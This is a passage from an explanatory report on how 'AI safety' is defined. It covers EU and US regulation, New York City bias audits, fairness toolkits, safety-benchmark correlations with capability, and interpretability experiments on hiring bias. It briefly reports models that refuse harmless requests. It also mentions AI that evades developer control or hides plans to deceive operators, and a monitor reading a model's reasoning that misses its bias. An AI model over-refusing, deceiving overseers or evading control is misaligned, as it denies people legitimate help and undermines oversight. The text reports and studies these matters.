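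The code builds on frontier safety frameworks that companies had already written for themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the code with five of them: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. These frameworks don't all cover the same risks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September.

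### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The experts drafting the EU code changed their minds about whether every signatory must assess the risk of discrimination.

| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Mandatory |
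| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Mandatory |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | On an optional list |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four as in the third draft | One of many examples to consider |

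The first draft, which the European Commission published for consultation, listed large-scale discrimination as one of six systemic risks. The drafters also asked readers which criteria should determine whether a risk was systemic. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group, argued that the list still heavily favoured "catastrophic" and "existential" risks, and that there was little clear evidence that current or imminent models made cyberattacks or weapons much more dangerous than existing technology did.

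The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still had large-scale illegal discrimination on its mandatory list. According to the draft, this could happen if many organisations used one model to make important decisions, or if developers built many products on a model and passed its bias on to all of them. The drafters excluded deliberate misuse and had started to apply practical criteria, such as whether the company that makes the model is in a position to assess the risk.

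In March 2025 the drafters moved discrimination to an optional list. They argued that a systemic risk must arise from the advanced capabilities that set the largest models apart, and that other EU laws, including the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, were a better way to deal with discrimination. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes both reasons.

The argument about capabilities has some support in the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants, but it is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. CDT replied that wide use makes a bias dangerous even if the bias isn't new, and that under the Act, systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. It also cited research in which larger language models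 understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. The research is good evidence that more capable models aren't automatically fairer. It doesn't show that this prejudice is specific to the largest models, but that is also hard to show for manipulation, which stayed on the mandatory list.

CDT's answer on other laws is stronger. Suppose a bank builds a lending tool on a general-purpose model, and the model rates people lower when they write in African American English. The bank's risk-management duties under the AI Act cover only risks it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by providing adequate technical information. The bank probably can't retrain the underlying model, and the company that could retrain it would have no firm duty under the code to look for the problem. Some systems built on general-purpose models fall outside the Act's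 high-risk rules.

The change also had practical effects, because the third draft required companies to set an unacceptable level for each mandatory risk but not for optional ones, and required outside assessors to examine only the risks the company had selected. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter from a group of organisations, objected to downgrading fundamental rights in general and two related harms, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

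The final text was a small concession at most. When signatories look for further systemic risks, they must draw on a long list of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy and the environment. They can then conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk for their model and take no further action on it. If they classify it as systemic, they have to follow the full process and can't release the model until they judge the risk acceptable.

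The code also lists "discriminatory bias" and a lack of explainability among the things that may give rise to systemic risks. Fairness and explainability work can therefore count as safety work, but only as a means of preventing some larger harm. A bias test could qualify if it showed that a model manipulates one ethnic group more effectively than others. A test of whether the same model rejects more job applicants from that group would qualify only if the company had decided that such discrimination was a systemic risk.

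This boundary already appears in template documents. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, wrote an example *Safety and Security Framework* for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the third draft. The framework's summary lists the same four risks, so a developer that copied the framework without adding to it would have no procedure for handling discrimination.

### American laws on catastrophe and discrimination

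California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has a numerical definition of catastrophic risk. As enacted in September 2025, it covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers:

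- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

This supplies a threshold, which most statements of the catastrophic definition lack. Fifty deaths is surprisingly low, fewer than in many plane crashes and far short of extinction. But the other conditions exclude most everyday harm. If a radiology model missed fatal tumours in 60 patients over a year, the deaths wouldn't qualify, because they wouldn't come from a single incident or from any of the listed dangers. A loan model that wrongly refused a million people wouldn't qualify either.

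SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. State officials can't veto a release, so only the developer's own framework is likely to stop one in advance. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers had weakened the bill by giving up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it.

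New York's legislature initially went further. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, gives its date as 1 January 2027. Illinois has since joined them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and colleagues argue that how California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere. Ziosi was also a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU code.

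In 2024 Colorado passed a law to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. It placed duties on companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending. Colorado repealed the law on 14 May 2026, before the duties had taken effect. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the replacement, SB 26-189. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the new law more favourably, as a shift of focus from the technology to its outcomes.

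The replacement has also met opposition. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the state had suspended enforcement after xAI sued over the original law in April. Colorado's attorney general scheduled a 26 October hearing on detailed rules. Business groups pressed for changes, and Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* lists possible conflicts with existing laws and the short implementation time among their complaints. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, described a July federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, even though the state had already repealed it.

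At least one American state, Illinois, regulates AI discrimination as well as catastrophic risk. Besides its frontier law, it has an amendment to its Human Rights Act on AI in employment, which took effect in January 2026. Older anti-discrimination laws also still apply to decisions that companies make with AI. But Colorado's rules may change again before anyone has to follow them, which matters to anyone who wants to fund governance work on fairness there.

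### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is the best-documented test of whether mandatory fairness checks work. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for these documents on the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

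Some of those employers had no relevant vacancies at the time. Consumer Reports' *New Research* narrows the sample to 267 employers with open jobs in the city. Of these, 14 (about 5%) had posted audits and 12 had posted notices, so the result hardly changes.

These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools at all. Others may have decided that theirs didn't count, since the law applies only if an employer relies on a tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. The students may also have missed documents in obscure places. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

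Employers also have reasons to keep an audit private. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Nearly all the audits the students found reported results that passed a common rule-of-thumb test for discrimination. That may mean the tools were fair, or that employers with worse results didn't publish them.

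Local Law 144 requires employers to report differences between groups but doesn't limit them, so an employer can keep using its tool even if an audit finds large differences. The drafters hoped that applicants would avoid biased employers and that vendors would improve their products in response. But applicants can't act on audits they can't find, and *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers have no way to know whether the law has reduced discrimination.

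In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that found more direct evidence of weak enforcement by the city department responsible for the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 possible violations, where the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's article, adds that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurate its reviews were. In a statement that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the comptroller's office said the department struggled most when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

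Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that the law, even without enforcement, led some employers to stop using automated tools altogether. Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the tools. Human recruiters can be biased too, and no law requires employers to publish audits of them.

### Whether frontier developers keep their promises

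Outsiders can easily check whether a company published a framework on time, but it is much harder for them to check whether a safety test would have stopped a profitable release, because companies make that decision internally. Much of the public evidence therefore consists of documents and their publication dates.

Developers have a mixed record of publishing safety documents on time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. xAI had released only a draft by then, and it missed its own May deadline for a final version. The Future of Life Institute dates xAI's framework to 20 August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card for about three weeks. People were therefore using the model before outsiders could see the results of its safety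 tests, though the delay may not have hurt anyone.

Anthropic provided the best evidence that a framework can affect a release. When it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because its tests couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It hadn't established that the model was that dangerous, but under its policy, the uncertainty was enough. The company added filters for dangerous requests and improved the security of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

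Eight days before that launch, Anthropic revised the policy so that the stricter security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. The company may have had good reasons, since defending against its own engineers is extremely hard. But it complied with its framework partly by loosening the requirements. In February 2026 it went further and dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were already in place.

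These examples suggest that frontier frameworks influence how companies release models but offer weaker protection when a company finds its own promise too burdensome. Laws could help. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore the framework it has published, although the developer can still amend it. Signatories to the EU code must record each change and the reason for it, review at least once a year whether they have followed their framework, and explain why if they haven't. Officials will at least see when a company has lowered its standards, which might not be clear from the new version alone.

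### Turning findings into decisions

A sceptic could argue that governance is safety work only if it changes decisions. On this view, a hospital that files a risk assessment but would have bought the radiology model anyway hasn't done safety work. The harm-based definition would still count the assessment if the hospital meant it to prevent harm, but a framework that never affects a purchase or a release can't protect anyone. It may make things worse if staff assume that a certified process has dealt with the danger.

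The usual reply is that technical work has the same weakness without governance. Researchers can discover that a model helps people make weapons, and the company can release it anyway. A framework makes the finding binding by specifying what the company must do next.

Suppose a test has a 60% chance of detecting a dangerous capability, and the company acts on one warning in three. The test then prevents a dangerous release 20% of the time. Better research that raised the detection rate to 90% would raise that figure to 30%, while better governance that got the company to act on 90% of warnings would raise it to 54%. These numbers are invented, and a company that already acted on every warning would gain more from the better test. Still, a fund that excluded governance on principle could miss the cheaper way to prevent the same harm.

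The reply works only for frameworks that attach a consequence to a finding. Under Local Law 144, an employer whose audit reveals a large gap must publish it but can keep using the tool. The EU code requires a company that finds an unacceptable risk to withhold or restrict the model until it has reduced the risk. In this respect the code is the stronger safety measure, even for people who care more about discrimination than about weapons. This is why CDT objected so strongly when the drafters took discrimination off the mandatory list.

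Some governance work affects decisions slowly. An incident-reporting rule won't stop the release that caused the incident, but ten reports of the same failure may lead regulators to require a new test. It would be unfair to demand immediate results from such a project. An applicant should still be able to name the decision the work might change, who would make it and how anyone outside the organisation would find out.

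## Fairness tooling: what it measures and whether that is safety

New York City's bias audits compare how often a hiring tool selects people from different groups. Fairness toolkits calculate that comparison and dozens of others, and can also alter a model to narrow the gaps. A smaller gap between groups doesn't always mean less harm, so it helps to know what the numbers measure when deciding whether fairness tooling is safety work.

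### What the toolkits calculate

Two especially well-known free toolkits are IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, which Microsoft started in 2018 and which became an independent project in 2021. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced IBM's toolkit, which came with 71 metrics and nine algorithms for reducing bias. *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) describes that toolkit's basic procedure, in which the user supplies each person's actual outcome, the model's prediction and the person's group. The software then calculates a chosen measure, such as the error rate, for each group and reports the difference or ratio between the groups.

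Many popular measures test one of three conditions. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) write these conditions in symbols in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*. In their notation, $\hat{Y}$ is the model's decision, $Y$ is the real outcome and $A$ is the person's group. The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".

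- Independence, $\hat{Y} \perp A$: people in every group have the same chance of approval. Fairlearn's name for this is demographic parity.
- Separation, $\hat{Y} \perp A \mid Y$: people who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group, and so do people who would default. Another name is equalised odds.
- Sufficiency, $Y \perp A \mid \hat{Y}$: people the model approves are equally likely to repay whatever their group, and so are people it rejects.

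Each of these sounds like a reasonable thing to want from a bank, but a bank usually can't have all of them.

### One loan model under three criteria

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In the first group 60 would repay, and in the second 40 would. The share who would repay is the group's base rate. In the first group, a model approves 48 of the 60 who would repay and 8 of the 40 who would not. In the second, it approves 32 of the 40 who would repay and 12 of the 60 who would not.

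| Measure | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 56 of 100, or 56% | 44 of 100, or 44% |
| True positive rate: approvals among people who would repay | 48 of 60, or 80% | 32 of 40, or 80% |
| False positive rate: approvals among people who would default | 8 of 40, or 20% | 12 of 60, or 20% |
| Repayment rate among approved applicants | 48 of 56, or 86% | 32 of 44, or 73% |

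The model satisfies separation because good borrowers have an 80% chance of approval in both groups and bad borrowers have a 20% chance. It fails independence because the groups' approval rates differ, and it fails sufficiency because the people it approves in the second group are less likely to repay than those it approves in the first.

The ratio of the approval rates is 44/56, or 0.79, just below the 0.8 that many people use as a pass mark for fairness under the "four-fifths rule". Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* explains that the rule comes from US federal employment law, where a ratio below 0.8 can serve as initial evidence of discrimination and a court then looks at the particulars. The rule has no validity outside that setting, so a ratio on either side of 0.8 doesn't show whether this bank broke the law.

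A little algebra shows where the approval gap comes from. If $p$ is a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate, then

$$\text{approval rate} = p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

The approval rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 for the first group and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 for the second. The error rates are identical, so the whole gap comes from the base rates. With different base rates and equal error rates, the approval rates can match only if TPR equals FPR. A model like that approves good and bad borrowers equally often, so it is no better than random selection at telling them apart.

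Sufficiency runs into the same problem. Among approved applicants, the odds of repaying are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

The second fraction is 4 for both groups. The first fraction is 1.5 for the first group and about 0.67 for the second, so the odds are 6 to 1 and roughly 2.7 to 1, or the 86% and 73% in the table. When base rates differ, equal error rates therefore always lead to unequal repayment rates, unless the model never approves anyone who would default.

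Bellamy and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues to show that a model generally cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. The exceptions are when the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly, and lenders rarely meet either condition.

The bank can still choose which condition to meet. Suppose it leaves the first group alone and changes only how it treats the second.

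| Policy for the second group | People approved | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Repayment rate among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model's decisions | 32 who would repay, 12 who would not | 44% | 80% | 20% | 73% |
| Match the first group's approval rate | 40 who would repay, 16 who would not | 56% | 100% | 27% | 71% |
| Match the first group's repayment rate | 30 who would repay, 5 who would not | 35% | 75% | 8% | 86% |

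The middle row shows the best case for reaching 56%, in which the 12 extra approvals include all eight good borrowers the model had missed. Even then, the second group's error rates no longer match the first group's. In the last row, approved applicants are equally reliable in both groups, but only because the standard is stricter for the second group, which widens the approval gap from 12 points to 21.

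A similar conflict underlay the dispute over pretrial software used in American courts. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk, which is a failure of separation. Northpointe, the company behind the software, defended it with a form of sufficiency. Both sides' calculations could be correct, and Bellamy and colleagues describe the dispute as fundamentally about which metric is right.

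The example also assumes that the bank knows who would repay. In practice it learns this only about people it lent to, and its records may reflect earlier discrimination. If they do, demographic parity may be the better measure, since it ignores the recorded outcomes. If the records are accurate and the differences in them aren't unjust, Fairlearn's guide warns that demographic parity may not meaningfully measure fairness. The software can't determine whether a bank's records are accurate or whether the differences in them are unjust.

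Grouping people differently can also reverse the result. Fairlearn's guide cites graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where men were more likely than women to get in overall. Only four of the 85 departments showed bias against women, while six showed bias against men. Women had tended to apply to more competitive departments. A bank that pools credit cards and mortgages in one audit could make the same mistake.

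### Changing the data, the training or the decisions

A bank that has chosen a condition can use a toolkit to bring its model closer to meeting it. The simplest method in AI Fairness 360 changes the weight of past cases before training. In the example, 100 of the 200 applicants would repay. If repayment were unrelated to group, each group would contain 50 people who repay and 50 who don't. The software counts each of the 60 good borrowers in the first group as 50/60, or 0.83, of a case, and each of the 40 in the second group as 50/40, or 1.25. People who would default get a weight of 1.25 in the first group and 0.83 in the second.

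In the reweighted data, both groups repay half the time, so group membership and anything that stands in for it are less useful for predicting repayment. Reweighting is sensible if the old records are distorted, but if they are accurate, it trains the model to overestimate how often the second group repays.

Other methods work during training. Fairlearn can search for the most accurate model that keeps the gap in a chosen error rate below a limit. Both toolkits can also train two networks against each other, one to predict repayment and the other to predict each applicant's group from the first network's output. The first network is trained to predict repayment well while making the group as hard as possible to predict.

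If the bank can't retrain a model it bought, it can adjust the model's decisions afterwards. Fairlearn can set a separate cut-off score for each group. AI Fairness 360 can pick out applicants close to the cut-off, where the model is least certain, and approve those from the disadvantaged group while rejecting the others. These methods explicitly treat people differently because of their group, which the law may forbid. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991, for example, bars employers from using different cut-off scores on job tests because of race.

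Bellamy and colleagues tested the nine algorithms on standard datasets about income, credit and reoffending, using 25 random splits of each. In their main example, on the income data, reweighting improved fairness with little loss of accuracy. Changing the decisions near the cut-off improved fairness considerably but noticeably reduced accuracy. Two algorithms designed to equalise odds after training made no significant difference. Results were much less certain on the credit dataset, which has only 1,000 records, so a small lender may be unable to tell whether its fix has worked.

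The toolkits' developers acknowledge their limits. Bellamy and colleagues write that their metrics concern who gets which benefits and do not capture the full scope of fairness. Weerts and colleagues say that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system, and that the right response to an assessment may be to argue against using the system.

### What happens when people use them

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched eleven people from industry use both toolkits for the first time. All had encountered fairness problems at work. They thought aloud as they tried to predict which Portuguese secondary school pupils needed extra tutoring.

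Nine of them assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring such features. None of the seven considered whether other information might stand in for what they had removed. A bank that deletes ethnicity but keeps postcode can easily end up with the same gap between ethnic groups, which is then harder to measure.

Some participants also changed the problem to suit the toolkits. Seven had set out to predict a number, such as a pupil's grade, but five of them switched to a yes-or-no prediction after seeing that the toolkits supported it better. This might matter to a pupil who falls just above the cutoff and gets no tutoring. Only two participants objected to choosing the type of problem based on what the toolkits supported.

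Eleven beginners working under time pressure may not represent experienced teams. But the accompanying survey suggests that many workplaces wouldn't correct the beginners' mistakes. Only 5 of 31 respondents said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, and 14 of 24 said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem.

Das and colleagues searched GitHub for public projects that used any of 13 fairness libraries and found 204. About 71% were for learning and exploration, such as tutorials. The rest dealt with practical problems in areas like health care, business and law. These figures probably understate practical use, because companies keep much of their code private and the researchers excluded real-world projects with only one contributor. They also read 4,212 posts from the libraries' discussion pages. Users often struggled to work out what fairness meant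 in their own case and to check the results after applying a fix.

*From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 181 software practitioners about why they adopt fairness toolkits. Those who expected a toolkit to work well, and those already in the habit of using one, were more likely to intend to use it. Habit also predicted actual use. The survey can't show how common the toolkits are, because Voria and colleagues deliberately recruited people who already knew about them.

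None of these studies measured whether anyone was treated better afterwards. A fairness project can meet the harm-based definition without such evidence, but a funder who wants to reduce discrimination should still ask for it. Deng and colleagues' results are a reason to fund training and domain experts as well as software.

### Discrimination as harm and as injustice

Weerts and colleagues describe fairness in terms of harm. They distinguish allocation harms, where a system distributes something like loans or jobs in a way that hurts a group, from quality-of-service harms, where it works worse for one group than for another. They mention a system that was less likely to recommend Black patients for extra care than white patients in similar health. Someone who misses that care may become seriously ill, so this bias matters even under the safety-science definition.

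If reducing that harm is safety work, it seems arbitrary to exclude work on other discrimination just because its victims lose money or a job. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept this conclusion and argue that political discussions about AI safety should therefore include researchers who work on social harms.

Other people think "harm" is the wrong word for what is unjust about discrimination. Ben Green and Lily Hu argued in a 2018 workshop paper, *The Myth in the Methodology*, that machine-learning researchers had treated fairness as a formal property of a model, although it is a contested moral and political idea. A court could use software with equal error rates to detain people who should never have been in custody. More work on the error rates would not fix that injustice, and describing the work as harm reduction could make the injustice harder to notice.

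The loan example gives this objection some support. The bank could equalise approval rates at 44% by rejecting 12 more people in the first group, which would cut the measured gap from 12 points to zero. But no one else in the second group would get a loan, and at least four of the 12 newly rejected people would have repaid, because the model had approved only eight people in that group who wouldn't. The bank could instead improve the model equally for both groups, which would spare many people a wrongful refusal without changing the gap much.

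A fairness metric doesn't measure harm, so a project can keep a promise to shrink a gap without hurting fewer people. A funder can address this by asking for the number of wrongful refusals and bad loans in each group as well as the difference between groups. Fairness tooling can still count as safety work under the harm-based definition, because the aim of preventing harm is enough, and most people who audit a loan model presumably do it because they don't want anyone to lose out unfairly.

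One could also call unequal treatment a harm in itself, whatever its effects. All work against discrimination would then count as safety work, but "harm" would mean much the same as "injustice". People would still have to argue about what justice requires, so Green and Hu's complaint would still apply.

A different objection is correct that a loan audit provides no evidence about loss of control, since a model could pass every test in both toolkits and still be hiding a plan to deceive its operators. That is a good reason for a catastrophic-risk fund to turn the audit down, but it doesn't show that the audit isn't safety work. The same argument would exclude a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, because the filter provides no evidence about hidden plans either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics papers have long dealt with injustice and tangible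 harms, while safety papers mostly deal with anticipating risks from AI capabilities. People from each tradition can therefore disagree about whether the same audit addresses the main problem.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposes settling part of this with data. The paper observes that bigger models score better on almost everything. If scores on a "safety" benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a company can train a larger model and advertise the result as safety progress. The paper suggests defining AI safety research by goals that researchers can empirically separate from general improvements in capability. Unlike the five definitions in use, this one doesn't refer to the type or size of the harm.

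Their test has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of a set of models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover things like mathematics, medical questions and common sense. Put them in a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. Statisticians call these weights the first principal component, $PC_1$. Model $i$'s capabilities score is $(B \cdot PC_1)_i$. For the 26 chat models this single number captured about 71% of the variation in all the capability results.
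3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by their score on a safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score is safer, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. The table gives their main results for chat models.

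| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 0.79; 0.62 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Supervising models on hard questions | GPQA; QuALITY | 0.78; 0.89 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions; CrowS-Pairs; Discrim-Eval | −0.37; 0.29; 0.33 |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | Three jailbreak methods | −0.28 to −0.43 |
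| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP, three subjects | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The alignment benchmarks correlate strongly with capability because they measure which answers people prefer, and people prefer a cleverer assistant. The main bias benchmarks correlate with it only weakly. On this test, the bias benchmarks therefore have the better claim to measure something other than general progress, even though someone who reserves "AI safety" for catastrophic risk would normally treat alignment as more central than bias. But a benchmark of preferred answers doesn't test for deception or power-seeking, so Ren and colleagues showed a weakness in how companies measured alignment, and much less about alignment research as a whole.

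A weak correlation also shows only that a benchmark measures something other than capability. The number of vowels in a model's name would probably have a correlation with capability close to zero, but it would be useless as a benchmark. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A funder can infer from it that larger models alone probably won't fix the measured problem, but whether the problem deserves fixing depends on how it affects people.

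The weapons results show that a measure can be important even if it is hardly distinct from capability. Those scores are almost an inverted capability measure, but they matter because a model that knows more biology can give more help to someone who intends harm. Measures that rise strongly with capability can also concern important problems. If more capable models make fewer dangerous medical mistakes, patients benefit, although specialised safety research may have less to add.

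Even among bias tests, the correlation with capability varied. Some questions in BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering) give too little information to answer, so a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. Others supply the answer in the text, so they mainly test reading comprehension, and scores on them had a 0.77 correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for presenting that half of the benchmark as a safety result.

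### Later checks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which gave usable results. Like Ren and colleagues, they found that several kinds of safety benchmark correlate with capability, but their results for bias are less reassuring. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy, the more commonly reported of that benchmark's two scores, matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they matched rankings on other bias tests.

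One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, so a developer could raise the model's score by improving its reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for new commercial models, so some apparent progress on bias may be progress in reasoning.

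They also asked whether different benchmarks' gender tests rank models similarly, which would be expected if the tests measured the same thing. Models' rankings on a benchmark's gender questions were closer to their rankings on its race questions than to their rankings on other benchmarks' gender questions. How researchers had built a test mattered more than which group it was about. The benchmarks can still be useful, because bias in hiring advice and bias in storytelling may be separate problems. But a company can't treat a good score on one as evidence about the other.

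Safety also doesn't seem to be a single quantity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three separate abilities explained the results much better than one. One was refusal, and models that strictly refused harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones.

Correlations from small samples can be unreliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents, including one in which a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Across nine models, the share of harmless records that a model judged correctly had a correlation of 0.85 with its general knowledge, but across 20 models the correlation was 0.16. On the same benchmark, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would get a higher headline score than five of the 21 models. Ren and colleagues' 26 chat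 models were a better sample than nine, but their figures for individual benchmarks could still change considerably with more models.

The general warning has held up, because later researchers also found safety benchmarks that track capability. The more specific claim that bias benchmarks are separate from capability now needs checking for each benchmark and scoring method.

### Bias as a test for alignment methods

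Alignment researchers often need a model that is known to rely on a specific thing it shouldn't, so they can check whether their method finds it. Bias is a convenient source of such cases.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a classifier built on a small language model to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could do well by detecting gender. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's gender about 87% of the time and their profession only about 62% of the time.

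The researchers used sparse autoencoders to list the internal features that most affected the classifier's answers. They switched off the ones they judged irrelevant to profession, many of which concerned gender. Accuracy at predicting profession rose to about 88%, and to 93% after some retraining, which is roughly what a classifier trained on balanced data achieves.

They did this without using any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. This interests people who worry about advanced AI because overseers may have no examples that separate honesty from a convincing imitation of it. If overseers can read a model's internal features, they may be able to remove the unwanted one without such examples. However, gender is easy to recognise, and the poor results for sparse autoencoders in AuditBench suggest that a deliberately hidden objective is harder.

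In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks studied a setting closer to real use. They asked commercial and open models to decide which job applicants should get an interview, and varied details that signalled race and gender. The qualifications stayed the same, so the groups had equal base rates by design and the conflict between fairness criteria didn't arise.

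Earlier studies suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate removes this kind of bias. Karvonen and Marks found that the instruction stopped working when they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points. Any bias favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Some models responded to clues as slight as the college a candidate had attended, and their written reasoning did not show this.

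To reduce the gap, Karvonen and Marks found the directions in a model's activations that correspond to race and gender, and neutralised them while the model ran. They found these directions with a simple artificial dataset, but the fix also worked on the realistic prompts. It usually reduced the gap to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5, with little loss of general performance.

The failed instruction should worry anyone who tests models for dangerous behaviour. A safeguard looked effective in a simplified test but failed when the prompt resembled ordinary work, and a monitor reading the model's reasoning would have missed the failure. A catastrophic-risk fund could reasonably support experiments like these two if the applicants explain why the method should also work on a model that is trying to hide something. The two experiments did not test this, because their models had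 picked up their biases by accident and had no reason to hide them.

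## What each label leaves out

Every activity in an "AI safety" programme can count as safety work while the programme misses most of the risks. A company could explain its model's decisions, adopt a governance framework and audit for bias, yet never ask whether the model can help someone break into a hospital's computers. A company that considers only catastrophic risks could likewise miss a biased hiring tool. Anyone who runs or funds such a programme can use a list of risks and a table to look for these gaps.

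### Checking a programme against a list of risks

The procedure has three steps:

1. List the risks. It is better to start from a list that somebody else wrote, because people tend to think of the risks they already work on.
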